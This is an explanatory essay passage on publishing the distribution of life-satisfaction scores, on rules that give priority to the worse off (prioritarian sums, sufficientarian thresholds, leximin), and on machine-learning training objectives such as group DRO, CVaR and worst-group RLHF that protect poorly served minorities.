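These corrections depend on his model, which assumes equal steps and bell-shaped variation in satisfaction among people with the same characteristics. If true satisfaction is distributed differently, the model may count real answers of 5 as rounded ones.

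Rounding can also hide low scorers, because someone who would have answered 3 or 4 says 5 instead and isn't counted among people at 4 or below. The effect should be small in the UK, where Barrington-Leigh finds hardly any rounding, but it could be large in countries such as Cambodia and Laos, where he estimates that rounding accounts for nearly a third of the answers between 3 and 7.

### Would publishing the spread reveal hidden suffering?

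The standard deviation is probably the best of these measures for a statistics office to publish. It reflects how far people's answers are from the mean, and rounding barely affects its rankings. But an increase doesn't show whether anyone's life has got worse, since gains among satisfied people also raise it. In one round of the World Values Survey, the Philippines and Ukraine had the same standard deviation, 2.3, and the same most common answer, 5. Their distributions were close to mirror images, with a long tail of dissatisfied people in the Philippines and a long tail of satisfied people in Ukraine.

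A fall in dispersion can be just as misleading. If the town's 200 most satisfied people drop from 9 to 8, all five measures improve, although nobody is better off. An agent rewarded only for lower dispersion would have a reason to cause this drop, which is one form of the moral objection to levelling down. Also rewarding a high mean would discourage it, but someone would then have to decide how much mean satisfaction a given fall in dispersion is worth.

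Very small groups hardly affect the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of people fall $L$ points from the mean, then for small $p$

$$\Delta\sigma \approx \frac{pL^2}{2\sigma}$$

while the mean falls by $pL$. The standard deviation therefore moves more than the mean only if people fall more than $2\sigma$, or about 3.6 points in the UK. If 1% of UK adults fell five points, the standard deviation would rise by about 0.07, which a quarterly sample of 20,000 could detect. If 0.1% did, it would rise by only 0.007, and chance alone can easily move the figure by 0.02 between quarters.

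Measures of spread also exclude anyone missing from the data, such as the town's 20 adults who live outside households. Publishing a measure of spread can even strengthen the incentive to lose unhappy respondents. If the 40 people who score 4 stop answering, the mean rises from 7.50 to 7.65 and the standard deviation falls from 1.20 to 0.98, so an agent rewarded for raising the mean and reducing the spread benefits from both changes.

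Barrington-Leigh recommends publishing and comparing whole distributions instead of looking for a better single number. He compared the share of people below every possible threshold on the scale, and could rank 53% of the 9,045 pairs of countries without assuming that the steps between scores are equal. Correcting for rounding raised this to 67%.

A statistics office that has already collected the answers can publish the share of people at each of the eleven scores at almost no cost. In the town, a reader would find it easier to interpret ten more people scoring 2 than a rise in the standard deviation from 1.20 to 1.39, part of which came from people who already scored 8.

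## Rules that give priority to the worse off

Even a reader who can see how many people gave each of the eleven scores needs a rule for deciding whether this year's scores are better than last year's. Using the mean is one such rule, which adds up everybody's wellbeing and treats the larger total as better. Philosophers and economists have proposed several alternatives that give extra weight to people who are badly off.

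### Four rules, four answers

Suppose a council must choose between four plans that affect three people, Rosa, Sam and Tom, and knows what wellbeing score each person would have under each plan.

| Plan | Rosa | Sam | Tom | Sum | Sum of square roots | Total shortfall below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 19 | 7.00 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 7.06 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 6.20 | 2 |
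| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6.00 | 3 |

Write $s_i$ for the score of person $i$. The rules are:

1. Under the sum, the best plan has the largest $\sum_i s_i$, which in a population of fixed size also means the highest mean. This is Plan A.
2. Under a prioritarian sum, the best plan has the largest $\sum_i g(s_i)$, where $g$ is a function that always rises but rises more and more slowly. With the square root as $g$, this is Plan B.
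3. Under a simple sufficientarian rule, the best plan has the smallest total shortfall below a threshold $z$, or $\sum_i \max(0,\, z-s_i)$. With $z = 5$, this is Plan C.
4. Under leximin, the best plan has the highest score for whoever is worst off. If two plans tie, the second worst-off people decide, and so on. This is Plan D.

In the move from A to B, Rosa gains one point and Sam loses two. When the scores are converted to square roots, Rosa's gain is 0.41 and Sam's loss is 0.35. In the move from B to C, Sam and Tom lose six points between them, but neither ends up below 5, so the shortfall rule counts only Rosa's gain.

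The total shortfall is the poverty gap applied to wellbeing, and it ignores all wellbeing above the threshold. The philosopher Roger Crisp's version of sufficientarianism uses that wellbeing to break ties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes it, the rule first ranks outcomes by a prioritarian sum in which any score above the threshold counts as equal to the threshold. If outcomes tie, it ranks them by a plain sum of the wellbeing above the threshold. With square roots used for the prioritarian sum and a threshold of 5, this rule also favours Plan C.

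### How much priority?

Prioritarianism is a family of rules, one for each choice of $g$. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe it as running from almost no priority for the worse off, which is close to the plain sum, to almost absolute priority, which is close to leximin. Economists often use a formula named after Anthony Atkinson:

$$\sum_i \frac{s_i^{\,1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

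The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much priority the worse off get. The formula is the plain sum when $\gamma = 0$, and it ranks outcomes the same way as a sum of square roots when $\gamma = 0.5$. When $\gamma$ is exactly 1, a sum of logarithms replaces the formula. As $\gamma$ rises, the best of the council's plans changes from A to B at about 0.4, from B to C at about 1.9 and from C to D at about 2.7. A prioritarian could therefore defend any of the four plans, depending on the value of $\gamma$ they choose.

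The same is true of the town's bad year, when ten people fell from 7 to 2 and 97 rose from 8 to 9. Atkinson's method converts each total into a score on the original scale, called the "equally distributed equivalent". If everybody had this score, the outcome would be as good, by the chosen rule, as the actual scores.

| Degree of priority | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ (the mean) | 7.50 | 7.55 |
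| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 7.45 | 7.47 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 7.39 | 7.38 |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 7.26 | 7.14 |

With mild priority for the worse off, the town's year still counts as good. The verdict changes at a $\gamma$ of about 0.9. A statistics office could publish a figure like this as easily as a mean, but it could not work out from survey answers which row to use.

Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995), made prioritarianism a major topic in philosophy. In the published text, Parfit accepts that a large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a benefit to the worse off, and says we have to judge how much is enough. He starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's, in which a father can move to a city, where his disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where his healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child at 20 in the city and 25 in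 the suburb, and the disabled child at 10 and 9. Nagel thought there was a strong reason to choose the city. The square-root rule favours the suburb, and Atkinson's formula favours the city only if $\gamma$ is above about 1.9.

### Which conditions the rules meet

Economists compare such rules by the general conditions they satisfy. Four matter here:

1. Pareto: if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, the outcome is better.
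2. Pigou-Dalton: moving a fixed amount of wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided it narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else.
3. Separability: the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on how well off the unaffected people are.
4. Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change in everyone's wellbeing.

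The entries below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, except those for the total shortfall, which follow from its formula.

| Rule | Pareto | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total shortfall | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crisp's rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

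Under Plan B, taking a point from Tom and giving it to Rosa would change the scores from 2, 7 and 9 to 3, 7 and 8. The sum stays at 18, while the sum of square roots rises from 7.06 to 7.21. The total shortfall also improves, but, like the poverty gap, it wouldn't change if the transfer were between two people who both stayed below the line. It fails Pareto because it doesn't change when a score rises from 8 to 9.

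Among rules that treat everyone alike and can rank any two outcomes, only prioritarian sums meet all four conditions. This is a fairly strong argument for prioritarianism, at least for people who accept the conditions.

Separability sounds technical, but it has a practical use when a survey misses people. Consider a rule that gives the lowest score a weight of 3, the next lowest 2 and the highest 1. It satisfies Pigou-Dalton, and its weights depend on rank, like those in Sen's poverty index. Suppose a policy would move one person from 5 to 5.4 and another from 10 to 9, and leave a third person where she is. (The numbers are a scaled-down example from the encyclopedia.)

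| Third person's score | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 39.0 | 39.2 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 22.8 |

So the policy is good if the bystander scores 7 and bad if she scores 1. If the survey missed her, the two remaining people would get weights of 2 and 1, and the policy would look bad (19.8 against 20) even if she scored 7. With a separable rule, leaving her out would not change whether the policy looks good or bad.

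### What each rule needs from the scores

All four rules require comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, though they differ in the kind of comparison they need. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a framework for turning each person's ranking of the options into a ranking for society, but it allowed no such comparisons. Adler and Norheim credit Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) with opening the way to rules that use them.

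Leximin needs levels that are comparable between people. It depends on whether Rosa at 2 is worse off than Sam at 7, but not on how much, so unequal steps on the scale can't affect the ranking. The sum, like the mean, needs comparable differences but not comparable levels. A prioritarian sum needs both, because the value of a gain depends on its size and on where it starts. The total shortfall also needs both, because it measures how far each person is below a line that has to mean the same for everybody.

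Suppose Rosa always reports her wellbeing as five points lower than it is. Her true scores under the four plans are then 6, 7, 8 and 9. The sum still ranks the plans in the same order, because every total rises by five. The best plan under the square-root rule changes from Plan B to Plan A. Under leximin, it changes from Plan D to Plan B, and Plan D becomes the worst. Anyone who wants to give priority to the worse off therefore has to know who they are, and can't learn this from a survey whose levels aren't comparable between people.

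Atkinson's formula needs even more, because its results depend on where the scale starts. If the survey ran from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, every score would go up by one, and the square-root rule would favour Plan A (7.74) over Plan B (7.72). And if $\gamma$ is 1 or more, a single person at 0 makes the total infinitely bad. An alternative named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak adds up $-e^{-\beta s_i}$. Raising all the scores by one multiplies every total by the same amount, so the order stays the same. Its ranking can still depend on the size of the units, so an office would have to choose $\beta$ to suit the 11-point scale.

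Leximin requires few assumptions about the scale, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of individual answers. If a survey records answers as whole numbers and has the same number of respondents each year, leximin first compares how many people answered 0. If 200 people out of 20,000 answered 0 last year and 199 did this year, leximin ranks this year as better, regardless of everyone else's answers. One respondent who misheard the question could reverse the result.

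Unequal steps also make it hard to tell whether a rule on survey scores is prioritarian. Going from 1 to 2 may be a bigger improvement in someone's life than going from 8 to 9. If true wellbeing is the square root of the score, then adding up square roots is adding up wellbeing, which a utilitarian would also do. The philosopher John Broome has questioned on similar grounds whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism. Prioritarians answer that one should measure wellbeing first, without regard to the moral conclusion, and Parfit stipulates that each unit in his examples is a roughly equal benefit whoever gets it. That works for philosophical examples, but an analyst who has only survey answers from 0 to 10 may be unable to tell how much of the curve in $g$ corrects the scale and how much expresses concern for the worse off.

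Prioritarians usually judge who is worse off by wellbeing over a whole life, while the ONS question asks about life "nowadays". A student who scores 2 after a break-up may have a far better life overall than a pensioner who scores 5 after decades of poverty. Parfit notes that priority could go to people who are worse off overall, to people who are worse off at the time, or to the most urgent needs, and that these can conflict. For example, treating a rich person's occasional painful illness meets a more urgent need than paying for a poor person's seaside holiday, even though the poor person has the worse life overall. A survey that samples different people each year can at best identify those who are badly off at the time.

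### Risk and the separateness of persons

John Harsanyi argued for the sum by considering which plan someone would choose without knowing who they were going to be. Someone with an equal chance of being Rosa, Sam or Tom has an expected score of 6.33 under Plan A and 6 under Plan B. If they want the highest expected wellbeing, they will choose A, and they will always choose the plan with the highest sum.

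John Rawls objected that utilitarianism doesn't take the separateness of persons seriously. Someone who accepts pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later gets the benefit herself, but under Plan A, Rosa lives at 1 and the benefit goes to Sam. The imagined chooser might have been Sam, but Rosa has no chance of being him. Nagel concluded that an arrangement should be acceptable first from the point of view of everyone's most basic claims, and only then from that of their less basic ones.

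Lara Buchak accepts Harsanyi's set-up but thinks the chooser should give extra weight to the worst possibilities. This leads to rules that weight people by rank, like the 3, 2, 1 rule above, which violate separability.

The same idea of separate persons underlies an objection to prioritarianism. Suppose a choice between two treatments affects only Rosa. One leaves her at 5 for certain, and the other gives her an even chance of 2 or 9, an average of 5.5. For her own sake, the gamble seems better. But the average of the square roots is 2.24 for the safe treatment and 2.21 for the gamble, so a prioritarian who goes by expected moral value must prefer the safe one, even though no one else is affected. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, reject the priority view because it misses the difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs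 between people.

Prioritarians can avoid the result by working out each person's expected wellbeing first and applying $g$ afterwards. Rosa then gets the gamble, since 5.5 is more than 5. But suppose the choice is between a coin toss that gives either Sam or Tom a 9 and the other a 1, and a certain 4.5 for both. Each man's expected score from the toss is 5, so the toss ranks higher under the revised rule. Yet the square roots of the two scores add up to 4 however the coin lands, compared with 4.24 if both men get 4.5. Prioritarians who follow the revised rule would therefore choose an option that is certain to turn out worse by their own standard.

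If the best option for a person under risk is the one with the highest expected wellbeing for her, every prioritarian rule faces at least one of the two problems. The sum avoids both, which is probably the best argument for it. Prioritarians can reject the assumption about risk. Perhaps a chance of losing three points matters more to Rosa than an equal chance of gaining four, so the safe treatment is better for her. If her interests under risk follow the same curve as $g$, the conflict disappears, but that would be quite a coincidence unless some argument connects the two.

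*In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons, and that even if it overlooks the unity of a single life, this doesn't straightforwardly count against it as a view about distributive justice. That defence seems reasonable for national statistics, because public policy choices rarely affect only one person, and the rule can guide choices between groups without also determining which treatment a patient should accept.

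### Levelling down

Giving priority to the worse off is different from valuing equality. When the town's 200 most satisfied people dropped from 9 to 8, inequality fell on every measure, although nobody gained. That drop is a change for the worse under the sum, the square-root sum, Crisp's rule and leximin. The total shortfall stays the same, so it doesn't reflect the loss, but it doesn't show an improvement either.

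Parfit used this kind of case to make what he called the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in one respect, even when the better off simply lose what they have. On this view, blinding everyone who can see would be good in one way, though it would help no blind person. Parfit thought many people would find this absurd.

Most egalitarians care about how well off people are as well as about equality, so they would never want to blind anyone to make people equal. Larry Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are, but he denies that it would be better to blind everybody, because equality isn't all that matters. Parfit (2012) replies that a theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make outcomes better.

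His own view avoids the objection because it concerns absolute levels of wellbeing. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe whether or not others are lower down. In the same way, he thought, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because her life is going badly, and would matter just as much if nobody else were better off.

The dispute matters less to a statistics office than to a philosopher, because prioritarians and egalitarians could publish the same number. Any rule that treats people alike and meets the Pareto, Pigou-Dalton and continuity conditions gives the same ranking as total wellbeing minus some measure of inequality. Under Plan B, for example, the mean is 6 and the equally distributed equivalent for square roots is 5.54. A prioritarian will say that 5.54 gives proper weight to Rosa's low score, and an egalitarian can say that it takes 0.46 off the mean for inequality.

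### Enough, and the very worst off

Harry Frankfurt, who gave sufficientarianism its best-known defence in 1987, held that what matters is whether people have enough, not whether some have more than others. Crisp adds that it makes no moral difference whether a benefit of a given size goes to a rich person or a super-rich one. This idea is less attractive when applied to a wellbeing scale with a line at 5 than to billionaires, since somebody at 5 is hardly the equivalent of a millionaire. Paula Casal objects that inequality can still matter once everybody has enough.

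Choosing the line is harder still. The shortfall rule's answer to the council changes every time the line moves:

| Threshold | Plan with the smallest total shortfall |
|---|---|
| 4 | D |
| 5 | C |
| 7 | B |
| 9 | A |

Another difficulty with Crisp's rule is that it gives people below the line absolute priority, so a tiny loss to one person just below it outweighs gains of any size to any number of people just above it.

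Leximin has this problem everywhere on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of people who share a serious chronic illness. One of them, Darsh, is slightly worse off because he also gets tension headaches. A pill could either cure everyone else or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill, even if the others number in the thousands. In the town, where the lowest score is 4, one person's fall from 4 to 3 would outweigh a rise to 10 for the other 979 people.

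The number of people matters under leximin when they are at the same level, since lifting two people from 1 to 2 is better than lifting one. Someone who believes that Jones, the injured technician, should be rescued however large the television audience may think leximin is nearly right. But Jones's agony was far worse than a missed match, while Darsh's extra pain is far smaller than what the others would gain. Leximin's ranking doesn't depend on that difference. A prioritarian sum does, but it also lets a large enough audience outweigh Jones.

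### Priority in public policy

A government that puts the same value on a point of life satisfaction whoever gains it is judging policies by the sum of wellbeing. Few governments have systematically done anything else. Adler and Norheim say that prioritarianism hasn't yet influenced governments as much as other economic tools have. Health policy has come closest to using it officially. In 2014, a group advising the World Health Organization recommended that countries choosing which health services to cover should consider cost-effectiveness, protection from financial risk and priority to the worse off. Norway and the Netherlands have taken account of how ill patients are to begin with when deciding which treatments to pay for.

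Adler and Norheim's book also applies prioritarian sums to several other areas. For safety rules, it compares three ways of valuing a small cut in someone's risk of death. Standard cost-benefit analysis favours the rich most, because it converts risks into money. A plain sum of wellbeing is much less biased but still favours a richer person over a poorer one, who has less wellbeing to lose by dying. A prioritarian sum that gives enough priority to the worse off cancels or reverses that bias, and it also gives extra weight to the young. In simulations of income tax, even modest priority tends to change the best tax rates significantly. Another chapter uses plain and prioritarian sums in place of GDP to track how Russia fared between 1995 and 2005.

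Most of this work relies on income and health instead of life satisfaction scores. Giving priority to people in poor health misses someone who is healthy, comfortably off and desperately lonely. But hospitals and tax offices have records on many people who would never answer a survey.

### Priority for people nobody has counted

These rules all rank lists of scores, so they give no priority to anyone who isn't on the list. Suppose the town moves money between services, and 70 people in households each go from 7 to 8 while the 20 adults outside households each fall from 4 to 1.

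| Rule | Judged on the 980 in the survey | Judged on all 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Better, by 70 | Better, by 10 |
| Sum of square roots | Better, by 12.8 | Worse, by 7.2 |
| Total shortfall below 5 | No change | Worse, by 60 |
| Leximin | Better | Worse |

If everyone were included, three of the four rules would give a council that cared about the worse off a reason to stop, but none does when applied to the survey alone. Changing the rule without changing the survey would not have helped the 20, and might have falsely reassured people that somebody was looking after them.

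Guessing a score for the missing people doesn't help if the guess is the same with and without the policy. Whether an official assumes that the 20 score 4, 1 or 0, a separable rule then ignores them, as it would ignore people the policy doesn't affect. The official has to estimate how the policy would change their lives. For a prioritarian sum, their starting point also matters. One person's three-point fall lowers the sum of square roots by 1.0 if it starts from 4, but by only 0.6 if it starts from 8.

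## Training objectives that protect the worst-off group

Engineers who train a machine learning model must choose a rule much like the council's, because training works by improving a single number. A model's loss on an example measures how wrong its output is, and standard training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Training with a worst-group objective instead minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

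### Why average loss neglects small groups

If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the examples and has an average loss of $L_g$, the average loss across all examples is $\sum_g p_g L_g$. Suppose 95% of a speech recognizer's users have a common accent and 5% have a rare one. Cutting the error rate for the common accent by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.95 points, while cutting it for the rare accent by 15 points lowers the average by only 0.75. If the model can't achieve both, training it to minimize the average will favor the first.

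*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measured this neglect on three tasks. In one, a model classified photographs of celebrities by whether the person was blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so being male predicted dark hair well. The model was right about 94.8% of new photographs overall but only 41.1% of those in its worst group.

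### Minimizing the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The name comes from the equivalent goal of doing well on any mixture of the groups that the model might be applied to. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so preparing for every mixture means minimizing that group's loss.

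An obvious method is to find the worst group at each step and train on it, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs shifts attention gradually:

1. Give every group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, and then a random example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size.
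4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses stay at 2 and 0.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After ten draws from each, the weights are 0.86 and 0.14, so the model adjusts about six times as strongly to an example from the group with the higher loss. If that group's loss later falls below the other's, its weight starts to shrink. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual. A proof that the method approaches the best answer assumes a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have.

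### Why group DRO needed regularization

With the usual training settings, group DRO often made no difference. Large networks can fit their training examples almost perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. Such a model is already nearly optimal under both the average and the worst-group objective, so switching objectives changes little. Its errors on the rare group appear only on new examples.

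Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was regularization, which is meant to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They either penalized large parameters or stopped training early. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group, with the penalty for the two photograph tasks and early stopping for the sentence task.

| Task | Average loss, usual settings | Group DRO, usual settings | Average loss, regularized | Group DRO, regularized |
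|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularization without group DRO made the worst group's results on the bird photographs much worse. When a model can't fit every example, minimizing average loss leaves the rare ones poorly fitted.

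The regularized model still generalized poorly on very small groups. The smallest group of birds had 56 training photographs, and the model was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on new examples from that group than on its training examples. For the largest group, the gap was 1.0 point. Adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group, made the model fit small groups more closely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

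A simpler alternative, similar to survey weighting, is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this was nearly as good as group DRO on the photographs (88.0% against 91.4% for birds, 83.3% against 88.9% for hair). On the sentences it reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% from ordinary training and far below group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling corrects for differences in group size but not for some groups being harder to learn.

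### Protection without group labels

Group DRO requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. Without labels, engineers can minimize the average loss of the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of people, which risk analysts call conditional value at risk, or $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. This average is an upper limit on the average loss of every group whose share $p$ is at least $\alpha$:

1. Among all sets of people with share $p$, the one with the highest average loss consists of the people with the highest losses. So $L_g \le \mathrm{CVaR}_p$.
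2. That set contains the worst-served fraction $\alpha$, plus people whose losses are no higher. Adding them can't raise the average, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_p \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$.

Together these give $L_g \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, whoever is in the group.

Suppose ten users have losses of 10, 8, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The overall average is 3, and the worst fifth, with losses of 10 and 8, averages 9. Any group of two or more users therefore averages at most 9, however the group is defined. If the worst fifth's average fell to 5, no such group could average more than 5.

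A model can train on this figure because

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_c\left[c + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i \max(0,\, \ell_i - c)\right]$$

where $\ell_i$ is person $i$'s loss and $n$ the number of people. With a cut-off $c$ of 3, the ten users give 3 + (7 + 5)/2 = 9. People whose losses are below the cut-off have no influence on training until they rise above it.

### When poorly served users leave

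A service that retrains on its own users' data has another reason to protect minorities. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled users who are more likely to quit the worse the system works for them. If $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users in group $k$, $\nu(L_k)$ the share who stay when the group's loss is $L_k$, and $b_k$ the number who join each round, the next round has

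$$\lambda_k' = \lambda_k\,\nu(L_k) + b_k$$

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join a service every round, and the share who leave equals the group's error rate. A group with 10% errors settles at 10,000 users and a group with 25% errors at 4,000. The second group supplies half the newcomers but only 29% of users, so retraining on average loss gives it less weight. If its error rate then rises to 40% while the other group's falls to 8%, the groups settle at 2,500 and 12,500 users, and the second group's share drops to 17%. The service's average error rate improves from 14.3% to 13.3%, but only because the second group makes up a smaller share of users. With the original mix of users, the average would have risen to 17.1%.

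Equal treatment at the start doesn't prevent this. In one of the paper's examples, a system has to choose a single number. One group wants −1, the other wants 1, and each group's loss $L$ is the squared distance between the chosen number and the one it wants. When the groups are the same size, the system chooses 0, which is equally bad for both. But if the share of each group that stays each round is $e^{-L}$, any small difference in size grows by about 10% a round, because the system moves towards the larger group and drives away more of the smaller one.

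Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy similar to conditional value at risk. Both methods ignore losses below a cut-off and limit the loss of any group above a chosen size, but theirs squares the losses above the cut-off. In a simulation with two groups that began equal in size and accuracy, training on average loss caused one group's accuracy to collapse after about 300 rounds in most runs. With the remedy, accuracy stayed at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that groups won't shrink below a chosen share if their losses stay low enough, but they acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice.

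Hashimoto and colleagues tested the remedy with people using a system that suggests the next word as someone types. Paid workers copied tweets written in either African-American or Standard-American English, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. For African-American English, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85, while results for Standard-American English got slightly worse. Nobody actually left a service, though, and the workers copied tweets rather than writing in their own dialects.

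### How pooled preferences hide disagreement

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Usually one reward model learns from everyone's comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this pooling works like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another. They imagine a college admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and would rather read something else, the chatbot learns to stop mentioning it.

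Suppose hearing about the grant benefits each low-income student by 10 and harms each of the others by 1. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to maximize average benefit. If low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, with 80% against mentioning the grant, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. No method that uses only such comparisons can always find the answer with the highest average benefit.

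Disagreement among raters can still be detectable. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one score, then calculated how much of the variation the answers explained. The share was 0.89 for ratings of helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but 0.53 when they mixed the two. A low figure is a reason to look for a hidden minority, though it could also come from careless raters.

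### Worst-group training for chatbots

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different tastes. Its accuracy for the minority soon fell below the 50% expected by chance.

| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
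| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Their alternative has two stages. In the first, an algorithm groups users by which of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The second stage trains the chatbot on whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

Across three pairs of groups, this chatbot's answers beat the original model's 56% to 60% of the time by the minority's standards. A chatbot trained with one reward model on ten-to-one data won about 45% of the time. But the clustering seems to have used equal numbers from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with a chatbot whose single reward model was trained on equal numbers, which won 52% to 54% of the time. With only 50 test questions, the gain over that chatbot could be luck. The users were also simulated by GPT-4, with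 tidier differences than real people have.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, and gave more weight to groups with higher loss, as in group DRO. They also told the chatbot which group it was answering. Using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, they improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. However, the preferred answer in training was always the most popular one in each country, so people who disagreed with most of their compatriots were no better represented than before.

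These 2024 experiments used small models, Tulu2-7B and Gemma-2B, so they are better evidence of how the methods work than of how they would affect today's leading chatbots. More recent research often trains models to give different groups different answers instead of one compromise. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) compares each reward with past rewards from people who share the same preferences, and reports faster training and higher rewards than the standard method. This helps a model learn unusual preferences, but it doesn't specifically optimize for the worst-off group.

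Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure how poorly each group is served with a ratio they call distortion. It is the highest average benefit the group could have had from a single fixed mix of answers, divided by the benefit it actually gets. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28 under a method that ignored groups and 1.08 under theirs, which means the group got roughly 78% and 93% of the attainable benefit, respectively. The ratings came from people, but the comparisons used for training were simulated, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than answering open questions.

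The method handles overlapping groups, and adding more of them takes little extra data. A group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10% to get the same guarantee. The guarantee weakens as people choose more consistently. If someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 73% of the time, distortion can be at most about 1.08 with enough data. If they pick it 99% of the time, the limit is about 2.3, because people who nearly always choose their favourite reveal little about how much they prefer it.

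### Wrong labels, noise and impossible cases

Slightly wrong group labels may do limited harm. In the hair task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for being male with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as smiling, for a total of 64 groups. With these labels, accuracy for the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% without group DRO. But lipstick is a good clue to sex in photographs of celebrities. If the groups were instead based on age and region, and the badly served people were spread evenly across them, every group would have the same loss and group DRO would have nothing to correct.

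Conditional value at risk does not need group labels, but the people with the highest losses may not form a recognisable group. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or college admissions, where particular groups have suffered past discrimination.

Noise is a more awkward problem because these methods concentrate on the extreme values that statisticians usually discard. Suppose 2% of ratings are mistakes with a loss of 10, a real minority of 5% has a loss of 4, and everyone else has a loss of 1. The worst 5% average 6.4, and the mistakes account for nearly two-thirds of that. Training on this figure will mostly fit the model to the mistaken ratings. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that handles noisy preferences better than ordinary training, but it is designed for unreliable labels,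 not neglected groups. If 10% of raters prefer the less popular answer, pooled data look the same whether those raters misread the question or want something different.

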